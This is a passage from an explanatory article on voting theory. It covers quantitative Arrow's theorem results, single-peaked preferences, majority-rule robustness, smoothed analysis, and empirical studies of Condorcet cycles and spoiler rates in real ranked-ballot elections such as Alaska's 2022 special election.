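Kalai's argument does not cover unbalanced rules, such as the one that favours A. To cover them, we first need a list of the rules that never fail. Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, describes every rule for strict rankings that satisfies IIA and always gives an ordering. Each of them sorts the alternatives into fixed tiers and ranks higher tiers above lower ones whatever the ballots contain. Within a tier of three or more, the rule copies or reverses one voter's ranking. Within a tier of two, it can use any method that lets either alternative win. One such rule always ranks A first and chooses between B and C by majority. The nine-voter rule above differs from it only when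 all the voters prefer B or C to A.

We will call these rules degenerate. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* proves that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, independent of the number of voters, such that any IIA rule for *k* alternatives that fails with probability below δ under IC is within *k*²ε of a degenerate rule. So an IIA rule's failures cannot become arbitrarily rare if the rule stays a fixed distance from every dictatorship and gives each alternative a fixed minimum chance of beating each other one.

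Mossel's proof turns on influence, the probability that a voter's preference on a pair decides the result for that pair. There are three cases:

- One voter has substantial influence on A against B, and a different voter has substantial influence on B against C. In a substantial share of elections, both are decisive at once. The short proof of Arrow's theorem then supplies rankings for these two voters that create a cycle, and under IC they have those rankings with probability at least 1/36.
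- No voter has substantial influence on more than one pair. The results then behave much like those of a vote among a very large number of people, and cycles have a substantial probability unless one alternative nearly always comes first or last.
- A single voter has substantial influence on at least two pairs, and everyone else has little. Either cycles are fairly common or the rule is close to copying or reversing that voter.

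The proved value of δ is exp(−*C*/ε²¹), where *C* is an unspecified constant. If *C* were 1 and ε were 0.1, δ would start with about 4 × 10²⁰ zeros after the decimal point. Keller replaced this with *C*(ε/*k*²)³, so halving ε divides the guaranteed failure rate by only eight. Up to logarithmic factors, no better dependence on ε is possible. But Keller's proof relies on Mossel's theorem for rules far from degenerate, and Keller describes the resulting constant as "extremely low" and probably far from the best possible.

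Mossel also proved a version with explicit constants, though its bound weakens as the electorate grows. Under that version, a rule for 100 voters and three alternatives that satisfies IIA and differs from every degenerate rule in more than 9% of elections must fail at least once in 36 quadrillion elections. That bound is too small to help a committee choose a rule. The theorems establish that the failure rate has a positive minimum for large electorates, but not whether a particular kind of rule could bring it down to one in a hundred or one in a million.

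Kalai conjectured, and Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved, that pairwise majority has the lowest cycle rate among balanced rules that give no single voter much influence, in the limit as the number of voters grows. With three alternatives, that rate is 8.8%. With four or more, majority rule gives the highest chance that one alternative beats all the others, provided the competing rules use the same method for every pair and treat both members of a pair alike. When Mossel wrote, nobody knew whether it also gives the highest chance of a complete ordering.

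*On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social welfare functions* proves that under IC, a balanced and monotone rule for three alternatives produces cycles in at most a quarter of elections. A rule is monotone if extra support never harms an alternative.

### Nisan's argument for rules that always give an ordering

Borda, IRV and most other practical rules avoid cycles and break IIA instead. Noam Nisan's argument, which Mossel sets out with some corrections, extends the theorem to them by using the two-draw rate. It works as follows for three alternatives:

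1. Take a rule F that always gives an ordering without ties. Fix which voters prefer A to B, and let *p* be the share of profiles with those preferences in which F ranks A above B. Two random profiles of this kind give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over all possible preferences between A and B gives the two-draw rate. Let η be a number that this rate does not exceed for any pair.
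2. Build a second rule, G. For each set of preferences between A and B, G returns whichever result is more common under F, and it treats the other pairs in the same way. G satisfies IIA because it looks only at preferences within the pair.
3. For given preferences between A and B, F and G disagree in a share of profiles equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is never more than 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the two rules disagree about any one pair with probability at most η, and about at least one of the three pairs with probability at most 3η.
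4. F never produces a cycle, so G can produce one only when it disagrees with F. The cycle rate of G is therefore at most 3η.
5. If 3η is less than Mossel's δ, G is close to a degenerate rule. F is close to G, so F is close to a degenerate rule as well.

A rule that always gives an ordering therefore cannot bring its two-draw rate arbitrarily close to zero under IC without becoming nearly degenerate. The tiny constants carry over to this bound, but the same steps give a usable figure for Borda. Whichever voters prefer A to B, the candidate preferred by more voters usually gets the higher Borda score, so G is pairwise majority. In a large electorate, G produces a cycle in 8.8% of elections, so η must be at least a third of that, or 2.9%. The same minimum applies to any other rule that usually ranks each pair as the majority does.

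Borda's actual two-draw rate is well above this. Its points margin between A and B has one part that depends on how voters compare the two and another that depends on where they place C. In a large electorate, the first part has eight times the variance of the second. Two draws share only the first part, so the correlation between their margins is 8/9. The margins therefore have opposite signs with probability arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15%.

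Mossel's theorem also extends beyond IC to any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, as long as voters draw their rankings independently. But the distance between rules then depends on that distribution. In the earlier Mallows example, where each swap away from a reference ranking halves a ballot's probability, pairwise majority nearly always returns the reference ranking in a large electorate. It is then close to a rule that returns this ranking whatever the ballots contain, so it counts as nearly degenerate. Majority rule still depends on the ballots, though, and would return a different ranking if voters' preferences clustered around a different one. Failures can therefore be rare under a good rule when voters' preferences have something in common.

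### Single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black identified the best-known structure of this kind, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Voters can disagree completely about which alternative is best as long as they share the arrangement, which might run from left to right in politics or from cheap to expensive in a budget.

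The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing a temperature for their porridge:

| Bear | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

Warm beats hot because Mama and Baby prefer it. Warm and hot both beat cold because Papa and Baby prefer them to cold. The majority ordering is therefore warm, hot, cold. The winner is the favourite of Baby, who is the median voter because the other two bears' favourites lie on either side of Baby's.

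If Baby had ranked them warm, cold, hot and Mama had ranked them cold, hot, warm, the result would have been a cycle. But Mama's new ranking is not single-peaked, because it puts the middle temperature last.

A cycle can occur only if some voter has a ranking of that sort. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities have at least one voter in common, so some voter prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them ABC. By the same reasoning, some voter ranks them BCA and another ranks them CAB. Each alternative is last in one of these three rankings. With single-peaked preferences, nobody puts the middle alternative last, so a cycle is impossible. If the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict, no pair can tie, so the majority results always form an ordering.

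Pairwise majority then satisfies every condition except unrestricted domain. It always satisfies unanimity and IIA, and it has no dictator as long as no voter is the median in every possible profile.

With an even number of voters, ties can still break transitivity. Hervé Moulin's "phantom" voter, an extra ballot that stays the same in every election, solves this. In the earlier two-voter example, the rankings CAB and BCA are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. If the phantom's ballot is CBA, C beats B, B beats A and C beats A, which gives an ordering. The rule still satisfies IIA because the phantom's ballot never changes, and it still satisfies unanimity because the real voters outnumber the phantom. The drawback is that the designer's choice of ballot settles ties in favour of particular alternatives.

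### Majority rule works wherever another rule does

Other restrictions on preferences also prevent cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, give the example of the 2002 French presidential election, in which polls suggested that nearly all voters ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. A cycle among three candidates requires three rankings, and each candidate is second in one of them and last in another. A candidate whom nobody ranks second therefore prevents a cycle, as does a candidate whom nobody ranks last.

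Dasgupta and Maskin asked which voting rule works for the widest range of such restrictions. They assume at least three candidates, strict rankings, and so many voters that they treat the electorate as a continuum. A voting rule in their framework picks a winner from each possible list of candidates instead of giving a full ordering. A domain is a set of rankings that voters may hold, in any proportions. A rule works well on a domain if it meets five conditions there:

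- If every voter prefers A to B, B does not win when A is available.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
- The rule treats all candidates alike.
- A winner remains a winner if other candidates withdraw. This is John Nash's version of independence, not Arrow's.
- There is exactly one winner, except possibly when the ratio of supporters in some pair takes one of a finite number of exceptional values, such as an exact tie.

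They prove that majority rule works well on every domain where any other rule does. They also prove that if a rule disagrees with majority rule about some non-exceptional profile from a domain where majority rule works well, then majority rule works well on some other domain where that rule does not.

To prove the first part, suppose some rule works well on a domain that contains all three rankings in a cycle. Divide the voters into many equal groups, and let the first group rank the candidates ABC, the second BCA and all the others CAB. Suppose a single group loses a two-way vote when everyone else disagrees with it. Then C beats A, since only the first group prefers A, and A beats B, since only the second group prefers B. By the fourth condition, the winner of the three-way election must also win any two-way vote that results from a withdrawal. This rules out A and B, so C wins and must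 also beat B if A withdraws. But two groups prefer B to C, so two groups also lose when everyone else disagrees with them. Repeating the argument with more groups ranking BCA shows that three groups lose, then four, until all the groups but one lose to a single group. This contradicts the assumption that a single group loses. Assuming instead that a single group wins leads to a similar contradiction.

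So majority rule works well on every domain except those that contain a full cycle of rankings, where no rule works well. The table compares majority rule with two common rules.

| Rule | What must hold for every three candidates | Most rankings possible |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | All voters agree on which one is best, which is worst or which is in the middle | 2 of 6 |
| Plurality | At least one candidate is nobody's favourite of the three | 4 of 6 |
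| Pairwise majority | At least one ranking is missing from each of the two possible cycles | 4 of 6 |

For Borda, it is enough that all voters agree on which candidate comes first, which comes second or which comes last. Plurality and majority rule can both work with four rankings, but plurality's condition is stricter. Single-peaked preferences meet the condition for majority rule, but they violate plurality's if each of the three candidates is somebody's favourite. Borda can also fail when preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier example, where three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA, both rankings are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, but the Borda winner changes from B to A if C withdraws.

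An earlier version of the paper, by Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), is closer to Arrow's framework because it requires a transitive social ordering and a form of equal treatment of alternatives that implies Arrow's IIA. Majority rule again works on the widest class of domains, but this result depends on equal treatment. If IIA and a technical condition replace it, a unanimity rule with a fixed order of precedence among the alternatives becomes robust. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020), the same economists add the requirement that no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. On any domain where some rule meets all the requirements, majority rule is the only one that does.

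These theorems compare sets of permitted rankings, not how often a rule fails in elections. A few voters with unusual preferences can put all six rankings in the domain, so that no rule works well on it, even if those voters are too few to affect a large majority.

### Slightly randomised preferences

Smoothed analysis allows for unusual ballots without assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it to explain why some algorithms are fast in practice even though they are slow in the worst case. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) applies it to voting. An imaginary adversary chooses each voter's underlying preferences to make a failure as likely as possible, and independent random noise then alters each ballot. The noise gives every ranking a fixed minimum probability.

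Xia proves that, for a fixed number of alternatives, the highest cycle rate the adversary can achieve either falls exponentially as the electorate grows or does not vanish. Which of these happens depends on the average share of voters with each ranking after noise, calculated for every mixture of voters the adversary could choose. If none of these averages contains a majority cycle, even when each tied pair may go either way, the rate falls exponentially. Otherwise, the adversary can keep it above some positive level in arbitrarily large electorates.

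Suppose each voter keeps the assigned ranking with probability 90% and otherwise casts a ballot chosen uniformly at random from all six rankings.

| Rankings the adversary may assign | A troublesome choice | Cycle rate in a very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| All six | A third each ABC, BCA and CAB | Close to 100% |
| ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA | Half ABC, half BCA | About 14% |
| ABC and ACB | None | Close to 0% |

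In the first row, about 65% of voters support each result in the cycle, and the noise is too weak to reverse majorities of that size. In the second row, all the assigned rankings are single-peaked, but A ties with both B and C on average. Noise decides those two contests, and in about 14% of elections A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the third row, about 95% of voters prefer A to each rival, so A almost always wins both contests and there is no cycle.

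With a little noise, single-peaked preferences therefore don't guarantee that cycles are rare, but clear majorities that fit a single ranking of the candidates do. For instance, if each voter has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, A fails to beat B among 1,000 voters less than once in 400 million elections. When the cycle rate falls toward zero like this, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions in nearly every large election.

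Noise reduces failures much less for rules that break IIA. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) count an election as a failure if some change in the ballots could make the winner lose to a rival without altering any voter's preference between the two. They prove that for plurality, Borda, minimax, Copeland and the Kemeny rule, there are starting profiles from which the probability of failure approaches 100% as the electorate grows, provided the noise is small enough.

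Noise makes failures that depend on a near tie rare, because few noisy profiles are close enough to one. But IIA failures occur across whole regions of possible profiles. Under Borda with three alternatives, for example, an election that A wins fails IIA if 60% of voters prefer A to B, because that majority is below two-thirds. It still fails if noise changes the share to 59%.

Xia left Arrow's theorem itself to later work. Flanigan and colleagues found that noise resolves the conflict between Arrow's conditions with high probability, but only trivially, because of how Arrow defined a dictator. They proposed a slightly stronger version of the theorem and left open whether noise resolves the conflict in that version.

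## How often do cycles and spoilers appear in real elections?

Majority cycles hardly ever appear in records of political elections. Spoilers occur in roughly 1% to 5% of elections under IRV, depending on the data, and more often under plurality. Researchers get these figures from surveys in which voters rate parties and from ranked ballots that election offices publish.

### Cycles in survey data

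The widest search for cycles is Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), which covers 253 national elections held in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021. Of the elections, 212 were parliamentary and 41 presidential. The data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international programme of post-election surveys, and average about 1,700 respondents per election.

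Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. For example, someone who gave B four points, A two and C one was counted as ranking B first, A second and C third. They treated equal ratings as ties and placed unrated parties or candidates below all rated ones. In a German survey that asked for both ratings and rankings, the rankings people gave closely matched those implied by their ratings.

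No parliamentary election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and only one presidential election did, Peru's in 2011. To allow for sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents to each survey. About 74% of the Peruvian samples had no cycle. When they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat every rival in 97% of them. In the first version of the study, a January 2025 discussion paper, they treated Peru as the one exception, but in the published version they conclude that none of the 253 elections has a robust cycle.

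They also checked every set of three parties or candidates within each election, which catches cycles among the losers. Five of the 8,099 sets (0.06%) had a cycle.

Even close contests rarely produced cycles. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results flipped while D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would be a cycle. But the only ranking that helps to flip both puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Any other ranking without ties that helps to flip one result works against flipping the other. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66, since few people who like the left-wing party best prefer the conservatives to the centrists.

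Barbaro and Kurella report that earlier researchers had found probable cycles in only two national elections, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. Their own data leave out several American presidential elections, because respondents rated only two candidates.

### Cycles on ranked ballots

Ranked ballots record preferences more directly. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 elections and a large set of internet polls.

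| Data | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Minimax returns a tie in two of the Scottish elections, so a tied pair, rather than a cycle, may have prevented a Condorcet winner. Ties probably also explain much of the high rate in the internet polls. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options.

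The clearer of the two American cases is a 2022 election for Oakland's school board. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives these results for its three candidates:

- Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165.
- Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753.
- Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322.

If 25 voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had taken the opposite view, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner. IRV eliminated Manigo, who had 37 fewer first places than Hutchinson, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick. Without Resnick, Manigo would have won. (Officials at first declared Resnick the winner, because their software had mishandled 235 ballots.)

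The other case is a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune points out that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five.

McCune and McCune also found cycles among the losing candidates in New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries for council districts 27 and 32.

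Elections with smaller electorates may be more likely to lack a Condorcet winner. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found a Condorcet winner in 99.0% of 521 single-seat elections. About 0.4% of the 452 political elections had none, compared with three of the 69 elections (4.3%) held by trade unions and similar bodies.

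### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Alaska held a special election in August 2022 to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots after removing write-in candidates:

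| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 47,407 | Peltola, Begich, Palin |
| 4,647 | Peltola, Palin, Begich |
| 23,733 | Peltola only |
| 34,078 | Palin, Begich, Peltola |
| 3,659 | Palin, Peltola, Begich |
| 21,237 | Palin only |
| 27,070 | Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 15,478 | Begich, Peltola, Palin |
| 11,262 | Begich only |

A ballot that names two candidates counts as ranking the third one last. The next table gives the vote totals for the actual IRV count and for a contest without Palin.

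| | First places | After Begich goes out | If Palin had not stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,787 | 91,265 | 79,446 |
| Palin | 58,974 | 86,044 | – |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 87,888 |
| Ballots with no candidate left | 0 | 11,262 | 21,237 |

In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the U.S. House, instant-runoff voting eliminated Nick Begich, who had the fewest first-place votes. More than half of his ballots went to Sarah Palin, but Mary Peltola still beat her by 5,221 votes. Without Palin in the race, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 8,442 votes. Palin was therefore a spoiler, even though she finished second.

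The head-to-head totals show that Begich was the Condorcet winner:

- Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446.
- Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,621.
- Peltola beats Palin by 91,265 to 86,044.

(Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but the ballots in their table add up to 87,888.)

Moving Palin to the bottom of every ballot would also put Begich above Peltola in the result, without changing how any voter ranks those two, so the election is part of an IIA violation in Arrow's sense.

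The 21,237 voters who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Peltola would have needed about 70% of them to beat Begich head-to-head. Among Palin's voters who did name a second choice, 90% named Begich, so Palin was almost certainly a spoiler.

Plurality would also have elected Peltola, with Palin again as the spoiler. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tried five Borda scoring systems and found that Begich would have won under all of them.

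### Spoilers under plurality and IRV

With three candidates and no ties, IRV can never have more spoilers than plurality. Miller (2023) proves this in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect* by sorting all possible profiles into eight types. Plurality has a spoiler whenever its winner is not the Condorcet winner. IRV has one only if there is no Condorcet winner or if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-place votes, as Begich did. In both cases the plurality winner is not a Condorcet winner, so plurality has a spoiler too. Plurality can also have a spoiler when IRV does not, because a Condorcet winner with the second-most first-place votes loses under plurality but wins under IRV.

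Miller wrote the note as a supplement to a 2023 study by David McCune and Jennifer Wilson, also called *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*. McCune and Wilson simulated three-candidate elections under IC and IAC and found considerably fewer spoilers under IRV than under plurality. Miller's proof shows that IRV was bound to have fewer spoilers in these simulations, but the size of the difference depends on the model. In large electorates, Miller's conditions imply spoiler rates of 17.4% for plurality and 9.2% for IRV under IAC, and about 31% and 12% under IC.

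McCune and Wilson also examined 170 American ranked-choice elections and found two with a spoiler under IRV. When they generated more elections by resampling the ballots, the rates stayed low. Graham-Squire and McCune later compiled a database of 182 elections, 147 of them also in the earlier study. They found spoilers in three elections: Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, the Minneapolis council race and the Alaska special election.

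Graham-Squire and McCune's database includes only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first places. An IRV spoiler is possible only in these elections, because a candidate with a first-round majority wins whichever losers withdraw. They estimate that at least 100 other American elections had a first-round majority, and including 100 of them would lower the rate from 1.6% to 1.1%. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three cases. If we treat the 182 elections as a random sample, the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 5%.

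Other researchers have compared several rules on the same ballots. Calia and colleagues removed one losing candidate at a time from 444 political and large organisational elections. Fox and Bruyns removed every possible set of losers from 396 American elections with at most ten candidates. Miller had earlier studied 2,642 English constituency contests from the general elections of 1992 to 2010, nearly all of them between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats.

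| Study | Elections | Plurality | Borda | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCune and Wilson | 170 | | | 2 (1.2%) |
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 | | | 3 (1.6%) |
| Calia and colleagues | 444 | 29 (6.5%) | 8 (1.8%) | 5 (1.1%) |
| Fox and Bruyns | 396 | | 13 to 38 (3.3% to 9.6%) | |
| Miller | 2,642 | about 300 (11.3%) | | about 120 (4.6%) |

Calia and colleagues also tested Baldwin's method and found no spoilers. Among the other three rules, plurality did worst and IRV did best, the same order as in Plassmann and Tideman's simulations of three-candidate elections. But the American studies draw on many of the same elections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate samples would be.

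The English rates are higher partly because three parties had serious support in many constituencies. Miller found no plurality spoilers where the third-placed candidate had less than about 7% of first preferences, and no IRV spoilers below about 10%. More than half of the closest three-way contests had a spoiler under either rule.

Scottish councils fill several seats at once with the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-seat version of IRV. A spoiler in these elections is a losing candidate whose removal changes the set of winners. Brubach, McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, found spoilers in 49 of 999 elections, or 4.9%. Under Meek STV, which recalculates the number of votes needed for a seat as ballots run out of ranked candidates, the number of elections with spoilers fell to 24.

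The largest collection so far has about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, some 2,000 of them political. According to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, IRV and Condorcet methods were the least prone to spoilers. The researchers write in the Milwaukee Independent that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as IRV. In Calia and colleagues' data, the ratio is about six.

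Not everyone accepts these cases as spoilers. In Burlington, the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes but lost the final round to Bob Kiss. Without Wright, Andy Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 votes to 3,477. FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect* rejects the claim that Wright spoiled the election. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but the disagreement is partly about what "spoiler" means. In everyday use, a spoiler is a minor candidate who takes votes from a similar major one. Under that definition, neither Wright nor Palin would count, and IRV's spoiler rate would be even lower.

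### What election data leave out

Many voters rank very few candidates. In 430 sets of ballots that Calia and colleagues examined, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4% filled in every place. If all voters ranked only one, pairwise majority would order the candidates by first-place votes. Cycles would then be impossible, and no candidate's withdrawal could change the order of the others.

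This is harmless if voters are indifferent among the candidates they leave out. But some voters have preferences that the ballot gives them no room to record. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, officials limited the number of ranks, so voters could not give a full ranking. Dickerson, Martin and McCune used 1,171 elections to study such limits in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. The limits can change the IRV winner even when voters' preferences stay the same.

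Researchers must also choose how Borda scores ballots that rank only some of the candidates. Using the same voters and rankings each time, Fox and Bruyns found 13 spoilers when ranked candidates kept their full points and unranked ones got nothing, and 17 when the unranked candidates shared the leftover points. The count rose to 38 when a shorter ballot also gave fewer points to its first choice.

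Many recorded elections were not close. In Fox and Bruyns's full set, 228 of 421 elections had a first-round majority winner. Calia and colleagues' data even include Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, in which Joe Biden's last rival withdrew before voting ended. Such elections belong in an overall rate, but they are little help in judging how a rule works when three candidates have a real chance of winning.

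Candidates who stay out of a race for fear of splitting the vote don't appear on the ballots. A voting rule that deters potential spoilers could therefore have a low recorded spoiler rate because the threat of spoilers is serious. The estimated rate for plurality could also be too high, because researchers derive it from ranked-choice elections, which may attract candidates who would not have run under plurality.

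Voters might also behave differently under a different voting rule. Calia and colleagues treat each voter's first choice as a plurality vote, but note that some people would choose differently if they had only one vote. In the English data, real plurality votes serve as first preferences, but some of those votes may have been tactical. Miller also had to fill in second preferences from national surveys, using the same proportions in every constituency.

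Alaska is a small test of whether voters respond to a spoiler. The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. Palin's supporters could have learned from the August election that ranking Begich first was their best hope of electing a Republican. Yet Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes. Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner, so this time there was no spoiler.

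Surveys avoid some of these problems but have their own. Many respondents give two parties the same rating, and such ties make cycles less likely. Barbaro and Kurella therefore added small random amounts to the ratings to break the ties, and repeated this 10,000 times for each election. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions. The surveys also treat each country as a single district, so they cannot detect a cycle among the candidates in one constituency.

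### Why the rates are so far below those for random preferences

Cycles are rarer in real elections than under IC or IAC mostly because real voters' preferences differ from those the models assume. Barbaro and Kurella checked every set of three parties and found cycles in 0.06% of them. The same test gives a cycle rate of 8.8% under IC and 6.25% under IAC in large electorates, so their rate is about a hundredth of the IAC figure. Their elections average 32 sets of three, about as many as six or seven parties form. With six alternatives, 31.5% of large elections would have no Condorcet winner under IC, or about 80 of their 253.

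Barbaro and Kurella found that people give lower ratings to parties farther from their own position on the left–right scale. They rejected a uniform spread of ranks for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. Preferences were rarely single-peaked for everyone, and in about half of the elections they needed three dimensions to describe the ratings. But voters seldom ranked the middle party last, so one of the rankings needed for a cycle was usually scarce. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

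The near ties in uniform models also matter, because Calia and colleagues found that voting rules disagree more often in close elections.

Much of the gap in spoiler rates comes from the use of different tests. Pandit and Cutrone used the existence test, while the studies of real elections use the removal test, which Calia and colleagues acknowledge is weaker than Arrow's condition. The IAC columns below show exact rates for three candidates and a large electorate.

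| Rule | Existence test, IAC | Removal test, IAC | Removal test, 444 real elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Borda | 87.7% | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| IRV | 100% | 9.2% | 1.1% |

For IRV, switching tests while keeping the same random voters cuts the rate by a factor of 11, and replacing those voters with real ballots cuts it by another factor of 8. Under the existence test, real ballots would make no difference, because IRV would fail in all 182 of Graham-Squire and McCune's elections, including the 179 with no spoiler.

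The gap between IAC and real ballots looks even larger among elections without a first-round majority. Under IAC, 56% of large three-candidate elections have a majority winner, and IRV has a spoiler in 21% of the rest. Graham-Squire and McCune's comparable figure for real ballots is 1.6%. Some of that difference comes from voters' shared political views and some from short ballots and weak third candidates, but the available data do not separate these causes.

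## Is a rule worse for breaking independence?

A low rate of IIA failure counts in a rule's favour only if IIA is worth satisfying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been written to justify the condition since Arrow published his theorem. Defenders of IIA mostly argue that it prevents spoilers, that it limits tactical voting, or that it bases decisions on preferences we can observe.

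### The case for independence

Maskin illustrates the argument about spoilers with an election modelled on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Plurality puts Trump first, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Suppose Rubio's supporters move Rubio from first place to last. Kasich then has 60% of the first places, and almost any rule would rank him above Trump. No voter has changed which of Kasich and Trump they prefer, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank Kasich above Trump in the original election too.

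This is a good argument against plurality, but it supports a weaker condition than IIA. An election can fail the existence test even when no candidate's withdrawal would change the winner. In a majority cycle, a rule can avoid spoilers only by declaring a tie or by giving up majority voting between two candidates.

The argument about tactical voting rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. They showed that if a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings and at least three candidates can win, it either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting a ranking. Proofs of the theorem connect this incentive to misreport with violations of IIA, and the political scientist Iain McLean concludes, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability."

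Under Borda, for instance, the two voters who rank BAC in the earlier five-voter example can make B win by moving A to last place. This doesn't work under pairwise majority, because they already rank B above A and the position of C doesn't affect that comparison.

Borda satisfies IIA if voters can hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Everyone who prefers A to B then ranks them next to each other, and everyone who prefers B to A puts C in between. A voter cannot move C into or out of the position between A and B without reversing their preference between the two, so moving C alone cannot change how Borda ranks A against B. According to a result that Maskin cites, this is essentially the only set of rankings of three alternatives on which nobody can gain by misreporting under Borda.

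Still, satisfying IIA does not prevent manipulation in practice. Pairwise majority needs a second rule to name a winner when there is a cycle, and by the theorem, voters can sometimes manipulate the combination. IIA failure rates also don't measure how often voters can gain by lying. When a hundred voters all rank ABC, plurality fails the existence test, but no one can gain by lying because everyone already gets their first choice.

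Arrow himself made the argument about observation in 1963. He wrote that we could ideally observe all preferences among the options available to society, but not preferences among infeasible ones. This is a reason to ignore hypothetical candidates, but not those on the ballot.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" in IIA is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with the 2000 American presidential election between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln should not affect whether Gore ranks above Bush. IIA also excludes their opinions of Nader, although he was on the ballot and preferences about him were as easy to observe as any others.

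Mackie's point removes a reason for ignoring Nader, but it does not tell us what his votes reveal about Bush and Gore.

### What losing candidates can reveal

*In Elections, Irrelevant Alternatives Provide Relevant Data* (Darlington, 2017) distinguishes a candidate's role as a possible winner from their role as a standard of comparison. Suppose each pair of teams in a league plays nine games. A beats B 9–0, B beats C 9–0, and C beats A 5–4. If the league suspends B and throws out its results, C becomes champion by a single game. But B's games are still evidence about A and C, since A won all nine against B and C lost all nine.

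To test the idea, Darlington simulated elections with 100 voters and 5, 10 or 20 candidates, all at random positions in a two-dimensional space of opinion. Darlington assumed the best candidate was the one nearest the centre of the voters. In each trial, Darlington used majority judgment, in which voters grade the candidates and the highest median grade wins, to select two finalists. He kept the trial only if both finalists beat every other candidate head to head, and collected a million such trials for each of twelve set-ups.

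The task was then to pick the more central finalist. A method called quasi-Borda chose the finalist with the larger average margin of victory over the losers. Another, quasi-minimax, chose the finalist whose narrowest victory over a loser was wider. Neither method used voters' comparisons of the two finalists with each other, so if data about losers were worthless, both would be right about half the time. The table gives the range of results across the six set-ups in each column.

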